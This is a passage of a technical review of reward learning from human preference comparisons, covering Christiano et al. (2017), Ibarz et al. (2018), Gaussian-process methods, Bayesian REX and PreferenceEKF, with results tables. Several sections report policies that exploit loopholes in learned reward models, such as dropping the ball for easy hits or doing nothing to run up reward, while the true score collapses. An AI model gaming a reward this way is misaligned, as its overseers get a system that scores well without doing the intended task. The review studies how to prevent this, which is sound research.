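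Training included an L2 penalty on the reward model's weights. A fixed L2 penalty is equivalent to a normal prior, but here the program adjusted the penalty's strength during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. The penalty therefore did not represent a fixed prior belief about the reward.

They also assumed that 10% of answers are random. The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but people can click the wrong button no matter how large the gap is. If Bradley-Terry gives an answer probability p, the adjusted model gives it 0.9p + 0.05, which never falls below 0.05.

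This changes how much a surprising answer affects the gradient. Under the plain loss, an answer with p = 0.001 has a weight of 0.999 in the gradient, nearly the maximum. Under the adjusted loss, the weight is 0.9p(1 − p) / (0.9p + 0.05), or about 0.02, so such an answer is probably a slip and has almost no effect on the fit. An answer with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.5 under the plain loss, so the adjustment hardly affects close calls.

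They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample drawn with replacement from the comparisons. The policy's reward was the average of the three models' normalised outputs.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. For every pair it would show, it sampled ten candidate pairs. Christiano and colleagues specify in the conference version that the clips came from the policy's latest rollouts. Each of the three reward models predicted which clip in a pair the person would prefer, and the program showed the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

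This rule avoids the fault in volume removal. If the two clips are identical, every model predicts 0.5, so the variance is zero and the pair gets the lowest possible score. But three models are a very small sample of the reward functions that might fit the answers, and Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation. They write that they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of information, but they leave this to future work.

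The value of information is the expected improvement in the final behaviour from an answer. Disagreement between models is sometimes a poor guide to it. Three models' predictions may differ sharply for a clip of a robot on its back, but if no good policy would end up in that position, the answer will not change what the policy learns to do.

### Results on simulated robots

Eight of the tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy controlled bodies such as a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Christiano and colleagues compared three kinds of training: with answers from people, with answers from a simulated judge that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

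They also kept the policy from learning the task in other ways. An episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks. Training was less stable, but average performance was similar. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers to equally efficient on every task except the ant, where they did considerably better. People had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

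With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the conference version, they add that differences in reward scale or exploration settings may also be responsible. Training on the true reward is therefore not an upper limit on performance in these experiments, and matching it does not mean that the reward model was accurate everywhere.

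The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. The tasks are also weak evidence that the reward model needed to be a neural network. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards are all second-degree polynomials in the input features, so a simpler reward model would have been enough.

### Results on Atari games

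The seven Atari games are better evidence for the network, because the reward model's only input is screen images. People answered 5,500 questions per game. Each question showed two 25-step clips, so the clips for each game covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps for which each policy trained.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies on six of the same games with DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to predict the future reward from each action. Christiano and colleagues had used A2C, a version of A3C, which adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. The table shows how training on simulated comparisons fared against training on the true reward in the 2017 study, then gives the two sets of scores as Ibarz and colleagues report them, all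 without demonstrations.

| Game | Simulated comparisons against true-reward training, 2017 | Score with A3C, 5,500 comparisons | Score with DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons | 20 | 19 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower | 13,000 | 5,800 |
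| Breakout | Never equal | 20 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though it often passes the first level | – | – |
| Enduro | Both have difficulty learning the game | 0 | 1,600 |

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm changed some scores several times over, so a low score may reflect a policy that failed to learn as much as a reward model that was wrong. (The 2017 paper also gives 350, 700 and 1,400 as the numbers of simulated comparisons for Atari. This looks like a slip carried over from the robot section, since the results in its text are for 3,300.)

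Answers from people usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers worked better than training on the true reward. A policy that drives at random rarely scores because it rarely overtakes another car, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

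### Backflips, and what an hour of answers costs

The method is meant to train behaviour for which no reward function exists. The researchers taught the hopper to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They taught a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to stay level with the other cars with about 1,300. They made the comparisons themselves, and they judged the results by watching videos because there was no true reward to measure against.

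Christiano and colleagues calculated that about 5,000 Atari comparisons took roughly five hours to answer, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of questions further would bring diminishing returns. In the driving work, the program computed for over a minute to save the person a few questions that take seconds to answer, which at 2017 prices cost more than asking the extra questions.

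### Removing one component at a time

The researchers ran six ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time to find out which parts mattered. They used 700 simulated answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried asking for comparisons of single steps instead of clips. Performance changed a great deal, and they estimated that matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

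The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, instead of training it on comparisons between clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains far more information than a choice. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varies so widely that it is hard to predict. In the games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

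**No L2 penalty.** To prevent overfitting, they used only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They plot the results but draw no conclusion from them in the text.

**Random questions.** They picked pairs at random instead of by disagreement. On some tasks this worked better than the ensemble's choices.

In the **no ensemble** version, they trained a single reward model, which also meant choosing questions at random. The fair comparison is therefore with the version that used an ensemble and random questions. The difference between the two is the effect of averaging three models, which the paper's text does not discuss.

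**No online questions.** They collected every comparison at the beginning of training. This did so badly that the researchers single it out.

The result for random questions conflicts with the driving studies, where active query selection clearly reduced the number of answers needed. Ibarz and colleagues also found that ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice, and it slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped the ensemble. The difference from the driving studies may arise partly because the ensemble is crude, and possibly also because a policy in training already narrows the questions to behaviour that matters, which a pool of random drives does not. Neither the 2017 paper nor Ibarz and colleagues compared the ensemble with a proper posterior, so good estimates of uncertainty could still have helped.

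### Why a changing policy needs new comparisons

In Pong, offline collection sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues attribute such failures to changes in the policy's behaviour as it learns. An untrained policy reaches only some of the situations that matter, so comparisons of its behaviour teach the reward model only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximises that part.

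Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, measured on the same scale. Then

E[r̂] = E[r] + E[r̂ − r],

where E averages over the current policy's rollouts. Training raises the left-hand side. It can do this by improving the behaviour, which raises the first term on the right, or by moving towards behaviour that the model overrates, which raises the second. Comparisons of an early policy keep the second term small only for the kind of thing that policy did, since anywhere else r̂ can be wrong at no cost to the comparison loss. New comparisons of the current policy's rollouts correct the model where the policy has moved.

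The 2017 ablation is an extreme case, since all its comparisons came from the start of training. Offline comparisons of more varied and more skilful behaviour could do much better. Ibarz and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained policies on nine Atari games with both expert demonstrations and comparisons, collecting 6,800 comparisons throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run, which had learned from comparisons of both skilled and clumsy play, and trained a new policy against it from scratch.

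In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policy did much worse than the original. It exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed. This over-optimisation occurred even though the same reward model had already trained one successful policy. The frozen model did not lead to significantly better results than the online method in any game.

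Timing seems to have been part of the problem. In most games, the learned reward matched the true score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. Ibarz and colleagues write that this makes a model exploitable in games where a policy can take advantage of imprecisely timed rewards. For example, if the model rewards approaching an object as well as picking it up, a policy could earn reward by repeatedly approaching the object and backing away. If the first policy never tried this, nobody would have compared clips of it.

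When comparisons continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind, mostly when the answers were noisy. Once the policy often exploited a loophole, that behaviour also appeared in the clips and was rated lower. They conclude that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

Most of these experiments used a simulated judge with access to the true score. Real people sometimes taught the policy the wrong behaviour, and more comparisons from them would only have reinforced it. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive.

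With online collection, the experimenter must also choose when to ask for comparisons. If most questions come early, the policy has a useful reward from the start, but fewer remain for behaviour that appears later. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and then asked less and less often, with the rate falling by half over the first 2 million steps. For Atari, they collected 500 comparisons at the start and fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. A posterior of the kind used for driving would have included all the answers, since with a fixed w an old answer is as informative as a new one.

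### Why a changing reward unsettles the policy

Each update to the reward model changes the task the policy is learning. A policy trained on an earlier version of the reward may have stopped trying the actions that the new version favours. Christiano and colleagues had this problem with TRPO, the algorithm they used for the robots, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. This limit is normally enough to keep the policy exploring when the reward is fixed, but it may not be when the reward changes, so they added a bonus for choosing actions less predictably. For Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy began to learn, because a policy that trains on meaningless rewards may pick up behaviour it cannot unlearn.

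The size of the rewards can also change between rounds of fitting. Comparisons do not fully determine the reward's zero point and scale, so two rounds can produce similar predictions from rewards of quite different sizes. Reinforcement learning algorithms with neural networks are very sensitive to such changes, so both studies rescaled the learned reward to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

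DQN also learns from a store of past experience, and if that store contained rewards, many of them would come from outdated versions of the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored the experience without rewards and recomputed the rewards each time they used it. They also held the reward model constant for 100,000 steps at a time. If the remaining changes in the reward did serious harm, a policy trained on the finished, frozen reward model should have done better than the original, but it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games.

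### Loops before 2017

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and his co-authors, and that the questions they put to people closely follow those used by Aaron Wilson and his co-authors. They say their main contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour. The earlier papers support that description.

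In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and uses that estimate to find a new policy, and the cycle repeats. Swarm robotics motivated the method, because simulating many robots at once takes a lot of computation and nobody knows what reward to give an individual robot. Akrour and colleagues tested it on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

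This early version already used a point estimate. The program represented each rollout as a list of numbers and searched for weights that ranked the winners above the losers by a margin, penalizing large weights and every ranking the weights failed to reproduce. This is a comparison loss with an L2 penalty, although the loss has a different shape from the logistic one and the reward is linear. Both changes in Bıyık's list were therefore present in some form in 2011, except for the step-by-step gradient updates.

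Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a more principled way of choosing the next policy. Let u* be the best rollout so far and u a possible new one. The value of showing u to the expert is

E[max(w · u, w · u*)],

where E averages over all the weights w that are consistent with the expert's rankings. The maximum is there because the expert will keep whichever of the two is better. Suppose that u* is worth 1 for certain, while u is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. Showing u then has a value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. A safer rollout that is certainly worth 1.5 has a value of only 1.5, so the program would show the riskier one. This is one of the two works that Christiano and colleagues cite for the value-of-information approach they left to the future.

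Computing the average exactly was too slow, so Akrour and colleagues split the weights into those that favour u and those that favour u*, and used one representative point for each group. They tested the method on two small problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing a monthly drug dose for a simulated cancer patient. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. On both problems, about 15 rankings from a simulated expert were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later had a human expert train a physical robot in a similar way in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

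Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded. That does not quite fit the 2012 method, in which the program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each rollout by the share of time it spent in each cluster. In that method, the expert had to judge whole rollouts. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead, which let them collect about 100 times as many answers for less than ten times as much human time.

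Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already used short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published in 2012. They kept a posterior over policies instead of rewards, assuming that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that more closely resembles what that policy would do. For each question, the program drew two policies from the posterior and ran both from the same starting point, usually for 10 or 20 steps. As answers came in, the posterior narrowed around the target, and the clips came from better policies. The loop contained no reinforcement learning, because updating the posterior itself improved the policy.

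The policies in their four test problems had between 12 and 100 weights, and the expert was again simulated. On the hill-climbing car, 50 carefully chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions carefully made little difference on two of the other problems, including balancing a bicycle. Active query selection had therefore given mixed results before the ensembles of 2017.

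Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, came closest to a Bayesian version of the full loop. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted reward and a measure of uncertainty for any behaviour. They then used a policy-search algorithm to train a policy on the predicted reward. After each round, the program queried an expert about a new rollout only if the predicted reward was uncertain enough relative to the noise in the expert's answers. The expert gave numerical ratings because a comparison yields only one bit, while people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something on a single scale, according to psychological experiments the paper cites.

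Three years before the Pong experiment, Daniel and colleagues had also argued for collecting feedback online. They wrote that the policy and the reward model have to develop together, because a reward model trained only on the initial policy's behaviour has no examples of good behaviour. They chose a policy-search algorithm that changes the policy smoothly, since the reward model is reliable only near behaviour that the expert has rated. A robot learned to grasp a box with this method, and the learned reward also worked for grasping a pestle. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) extended the tests to a real robot swinging up a pendulum. The Gaussian process still used a short list of features of each rollout, such as the smallest distance to a goal, and the researchers assumed that someone had already chosen these features.

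## Keeping a posterior over non-linear rewards

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the reward non-linear and stopped keeping a posterior, but it is possible to keep a posterior over non-linear rewards. Gaussian processes had done this on small problems since 2005, and two later methods do it for neural networks. All three avoid the computation that exact inference would require by limiting what the posterior covers or what shape it can take.

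### What a full posterior costs

The simplest useful description of a posterior over several weights is a normal distribution. It needs a mean for each weight and a covariance for each pair of weights, because comparisons may determine the sum of two weights quite precisely while leaving each one uncertain. For d weights, the covariance matrix has d² entries:

| Reward | Weights (d) | Entries (d²) | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
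|---|---|---|---|
| Driving reward with four features | 4 | 16 | 64 bytes |
| Middle layer of the 2017 robot reward model | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
| Network with a million weights | 1 million | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| Network with a billion weights | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 4 million terabytes |

The matrix is symmetric, so a program can store only about half of it, but even that half soon becomes too large for any computer as d grows. Many calculations also need the matrix's inverse, which takes time proportional to d³ to compute with standard methods.

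Even the full matrix would give only an approximation, because a neural network's posterior has many peaks and a normal distribution has one. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same reward. Random-walk sampling can represent any shape in principle, but it would have to move between these peaks. Exact inference over all the weights of a large network is therefore impractical, and researchers have to decide which parts of the posterior to keep.

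### Gaussian processes

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoided weights altogether. Their method gives every item x an unknown reward f(x) and treats the rewards of all the items as one large normal distribution. Before anyone answers, each item has an expected reward of 0, and the covariance between two items depends on how far apart their features are:

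k(x, x′) = exp(−θ × distance²).

With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.99 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. An answer about one item therefore shifts the estimates for similar items but hardly affects those for very different ones. Unlike a weighted sum, which can only rise or only fall as a feature increases, the reward can follow any smooth curve.

Chu and Ghahramani use the Thurstone model of choice in place of Bradley-Terry:

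P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and σ is the size of the random disturbance to each reward. Multiplying the normal prior by this curve gives a posterior that is no longer normal. They therefore use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of rewards and centres a normal distribution there, with the same curvature as the true posterior at that point. They prove that the search is convex, so it cannot get stuck at a false peak.

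A small example illustrates the error. Suppose A and B are so different that their rewards are independent under the prior, each with variance 1, and that √2 σ = 1. A person picks A over B once.

| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of A over B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Probability that the person picks A again | 0.73 | 0.70 |

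The approximation is too low because the exact posterior is skewed, with its peak below its mean. Expectation propagation is slower but more accurate.

The Laplace approximation also gives a formula for P(answers), the integral that Metropolis-Hastings sampling avoids. Chu and Ghahramani choose the θ and σ that maximize this probability, so the comparisons determine how smooth the reward should be. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had to hold back some comparisons to tune their penalty. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the 2005 model to cases where differences are too small for people to notice or where people have several conflicting goals.

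### Choosing questions for a flexible reward

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, applied the model to robot trajectories. The reward is still a function of a few features, but these need less preparation. For the driving simulator, they used the plain distance d to the lane centre instead of the earlier work's exp(−30d²), because a Gaussian process can learn the shape of that curve from the answers.

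Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, as in the later driving work. With a linear reward, the program samples the weights once and reuses them to score every pair. A Gaussian process would need many samples for each trajectory, so they derived a formula that uses only the expected reward of each trajectory and the variance of the difference between the two rewards.

In the example above, A and B have equal expected rewards before the first answer, and the difference between their rewards has a variance of 2. Asking about them should yield about 0.41 bits. Asking about two similar trajectories, whose reward difference has a variance of 0.1, should yield about 0.04 bits, and asking about two identical ones should yield zero. The predicted probability is 0.5 in all three cases, so choosing the most informative question requires the variance.

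In simulation, the true reward was either linear or a second-degree polynomial, and the program asked up to 200 questions. When the true reward was a polynomial, the Gaussian process learned better than a linear model on both driving and ball tossing. When it was linear, the Gaussian process could match the linear model. In the journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues added a swimming robot with 10 features taken directly from its states and actions. With this robot, the Gaussian process did worse than the linear model on linear rewards and was still improving after 200 questions, which they attribute to the larger number of features.

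Chosen questions clearly beat random ones in these simulations, but the result depends on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull because the car edges backwards and forwards or the robot misses the object, so Bıyık and colleagues tested the reward on a deliberately varied set. They acknowledge that random questions could look just as good or better on a larger test set full of dull trajectories.

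In a study with 10 people, a Fetch robot played a version of mini-golf. Each person privately scored eight targets from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. It asked 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions to test the predictions. It then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and people rated the shots from 1 to 9.

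| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first method's lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The task was inevitably hard for the linear reward, which is always highest at an extreme speed and angle and so can't be highest at a target in the middle. But choosing the questions also helped the Gaussian process, which learned a usable non-linear reward from 15 answers, far fewer than the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each robot task.

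### The cost of more comparisons

The covariance matrix of a Gaussian process has a row for every behaviour compared. If every question shows two new behaviours, N comparisons give a matrix with (2N)² entries. That is 900 entries after the 15 questions of the golf study and 160,000 after the 200 questions of the simulations. The 5,500 comparisons of an Atari game would give 121 million entries, and 100,000 comparisons would give 40 billion, or 160 gigabytes.

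The time needed to compute the posterior grows with the cube of the number of behaviours, so twice as many behaviours take eight times as long. Chu and Ghahramani point out that only distinct items count. Repeated comparisons among the same 50 items don't increase the number, but a policy in training keeps producing new behaviour. Faster approximations use only some of the items.

The other limit is the number of features. Bıyık and colleagues assume that it is small and say that using the raw trajectory as the features is usually unrealistic. A Gaussian process on distances between Atari screens would have a similar problem, since two screens can differ in thousands of pixels without differing in any way that matters to the game. So Gaussian processes could not simply have replaced the neural network in the 2017 Atari experiments, although they might have suited some of the robot tasks.

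### Exoskeleton gaits and other costly answers

Gaussian processes suit problems where each answer takes a lot of effort. One example is tuning the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. The wearer has to walk in a gait before judging it, so collecting thousands of comparisons is not feasible.

Maegan Tucker and co-authors, whose work Bıyık and colleagues describe, used Thompson sampling to search for the best exoskeleton gait. The program draws a reward function at random from the posterior and finds the gait that maximises it. After the first question, the wearer compares each new gait with the one they preferred in the previous question. Early draws differ widely, so the wearer tries varied gaits. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike, and so do the suggested gaits. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*,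 also includes experiments with lower-body exoskeletons.

The goal here is to find the best gait, so there is no need to learn which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse. Ordinary information gain wastes questions on such pairs because it is designed to learn the reward everywhere. In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues tried making one of the two trajectories the current best guess and using information gain to choose the other. In simulations, this came closest to the best trajectory when questions were few. The unrestricted method sometimes did better, but only after many questions, and it took much longer to compute.

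Kupcsik et al. (2018), whose work the journal version also describes, taught a robot to hand objects to people, using a Gaussian process to keep a posterior over a non-linear reward. They trained a policy on the learned reward and collected the next comparisons online from that policy, though it had only a few parameters.

### Bayesian REX: sampling only the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, kept a posterior over rewards computed from Atari screens. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX, has three steps:

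1. Train a neural network to compress each game state s into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s).
2. Freeze the network and write the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, R(s) = w · φ(s).
3. Sample the 64 weights in w from their posterior, using the Bradley-Terry model and a random walk.

The third step applies the method from the driving work to learned features instead of hand-picked ones. Good features are hard to learn from very few comparisons, because the comparison loss alone may produce features that fit those comparisons but miss what matters in the game. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained the network on tasks that need no human answers, such as predicting the next state, identifying the action taken between two states, and estimating how far apart in time two states are. Training the features on both comparisons and these tasks led to better play than training them on either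 alone.

Freezing the features makes sampling fast. The program adds up φ(s) over each demonstration once and stores the total. With 12 demonstrations, checking a proposed w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however large the frozen network is. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, without its graphics processor. Earlier Bayesian methods that learned from demonstrations alone had to train a new policy for every proposed reward, because they judged a reward by how well the demonstrator's actions suited it. Brown and colleagues put the time for this at more than 10 hours per sample. Learning from comparisons avoids this training, because the program only has to add up rewards and check which total is larger.

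Bayesian REX was tested on five games, with 12 mediocre demonstrations per game and the 66 comparisons between them. The game's true score decided each comparison, so no human judgement was involved. T-REX, an earlier method, learned a point estimate of the reward from the same demonstrations. The table shows the average score of policies trained on each method's reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, posterior average | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
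|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

The posterior average beat T-REX on three games and lost on two, so keeping a posterior did not consistently raise or lower performance. The two right-hand columns isolate the effect of averaging, since both come from the same posterior. Their scores are close on Beam Rider and Breakout, but on Enduro the average scored more than three times as much as the single most probable reward.

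### Bounding a policy's performance

Brown and colleagues also used the samples to judge policies without access to the true score. They measured each policy's expected total of each feature, then multiplied those totals by every sampled w to get one predicted return per sample. The average of these returns is the best guess, and the 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, which the policy's return exceeds with 95% probability according to the posterior.

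| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest partly trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, strongest partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
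| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the policy that does nothing has the highest average predicted return, so selecting by the average would choose it. Better demonstrations tended to last longer, so the learned reward may give a little credit for every step, and doing nothing keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps. The policy's 5th percentile return is low because some rewards that also fit the comparisons penalize those extra steps heavily.

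The cautious estimate can rank an excellent policy low, because unfamiliar behaviour makes the posterior wide. In Breakout, the best policy in the table has by far the lowest 5th percentile. The demonstrations never scored above 32, so the comparisons don't rule out that hitting the higher rows of bricks is bad.

Brown and colleagues resolved the problem with more comparisons. They added one rollout from the good policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the policy that does nothing, ranked below them. After they sampled again, the good policy's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's average fell from 41.2 to −5.0. Comparisons of the current policy's behaviour had also worked in the 2017 and 2018 Atari experiments, but here the posterior indicated which policies needed them.

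The posterior in Bayesian REX covers only the last layer, so it leaves out uncertainty about the features, as in the driving work.

### A Kalman filter in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let every layer of the network change, but only in a limited number of directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the reward model by gradient descent on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. From these it extracts 200 directions in which the weights can move together. The full list of weights is then

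θ = θ* + A z,

where θ* is the end point of that first training, A holds the 200 directions and z says how far to move along each one. The method keeps a normal posterior over z, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries whatever the size of the network.

An extended Kalman filter updates this posterior. Engineers use Kalman filters to track quantities they cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z and each answer is a measurement. Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers A, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. The mean of the posterior then changes by

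K × (y − p).

Gradient descent on the comparison loss also scales its step by y − p. The filter differs in its factor K, which it computes from the covariance matrix. K makes the steps large in directions where the posterior is wide and small where earlier answers have narrowed it. Each update also shrinks the covariance. The filter keeps only the mean and covariance, so it can discard each answer after the update. The ensemble in these experiments, however, trains again on all the answers after every question.

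The filter gains this speed by simplifying the choice model. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight line around the current estimate and treats the answer as a measurement with normal noise of fixed variance, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07. An answer that is wrong about 8% of the time has this variance, which roughly matches their simulated answers on average, but the variance is about 0.25 when the two options are almost equally good.

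In the one-weight example with a standard normal prior, a single answer should move the mean from 0 to 0.41 and reduce the variance from 1 to 0.83. One plain step of the filter with a noise variance of 0.07 moves the mean to 0.94 and reduces the variance to 0.53, which is too large an update for one answer. With a noise variance of 0.25, the mean becomes 0.40 and the variance 0.80, which is nearly right. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, and that too little measurement noise led to overfitting.

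### How the filter compares with other approximations

The main tests used 12 sets of recorded trajectories, including some from simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The program asked a simulated person 60 questions, and the reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units, as in the 2017 robot experiments. Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty: an ensemble of five networks, dropout used to generate varied predictions, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and sampling of the last layer's weights. Last-layer sampling resembles Bayesian REX, but its sampler uses the slope of the posterior to choose its moves instead of taking a random walk. Methods scored higher if they predicted unseen answers well after few questions.

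| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead in the score | Gain from chosen over random questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Ensemble | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

PreferenceEKF clearly learned faster than three of the alternatives and about as fast as last-layer sampling. Choosing questions by information gain made no significant difference to its performance. The ensemble benefited most from choosing questions this way but still finished behind PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how it fits the reward, even though Zhou and Biyik designed it for active query selection. They suggest that it may overfit the first eight comparisons less than the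 methods that use gradient descent.

PreferenceEKF was also much faster, taking about 12 minutes per run, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, since the others retrain on all the data after every answer. When they cut the others' computing to match, the methods based on gradient descent failed to learn, and last-layer sampling still worked but took longer. Last-layer sampling took five minutes in Bayesian REX, but Brown and colleagues sampled only once, using a fixed set of comparisons, while here the sampling had to be repeated after each of the 60 answers.

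Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. On the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble with chosen questions.

The method did less well with real human answers. On crowd-sourced comparisons, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and choosing the questions never worked better than asking random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the answers came from many people with different preferences. A normal posterior has a single peak, so it cannot represent two groups who want opposite things. The method did better on recordings from real robot arms, but the researchers generated those comparisons by pairing successful attempts with failed ones.

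For rewards computed from images, Zhou and Biyik trained an image network on 150 comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter on the layers above it in a 500-dimensional subspace. PreferenceEKF then performed about as well as the ensemble. Zhou and Biyik do not know whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models. Other researchers have tried the Laplace approximation for models of that size.

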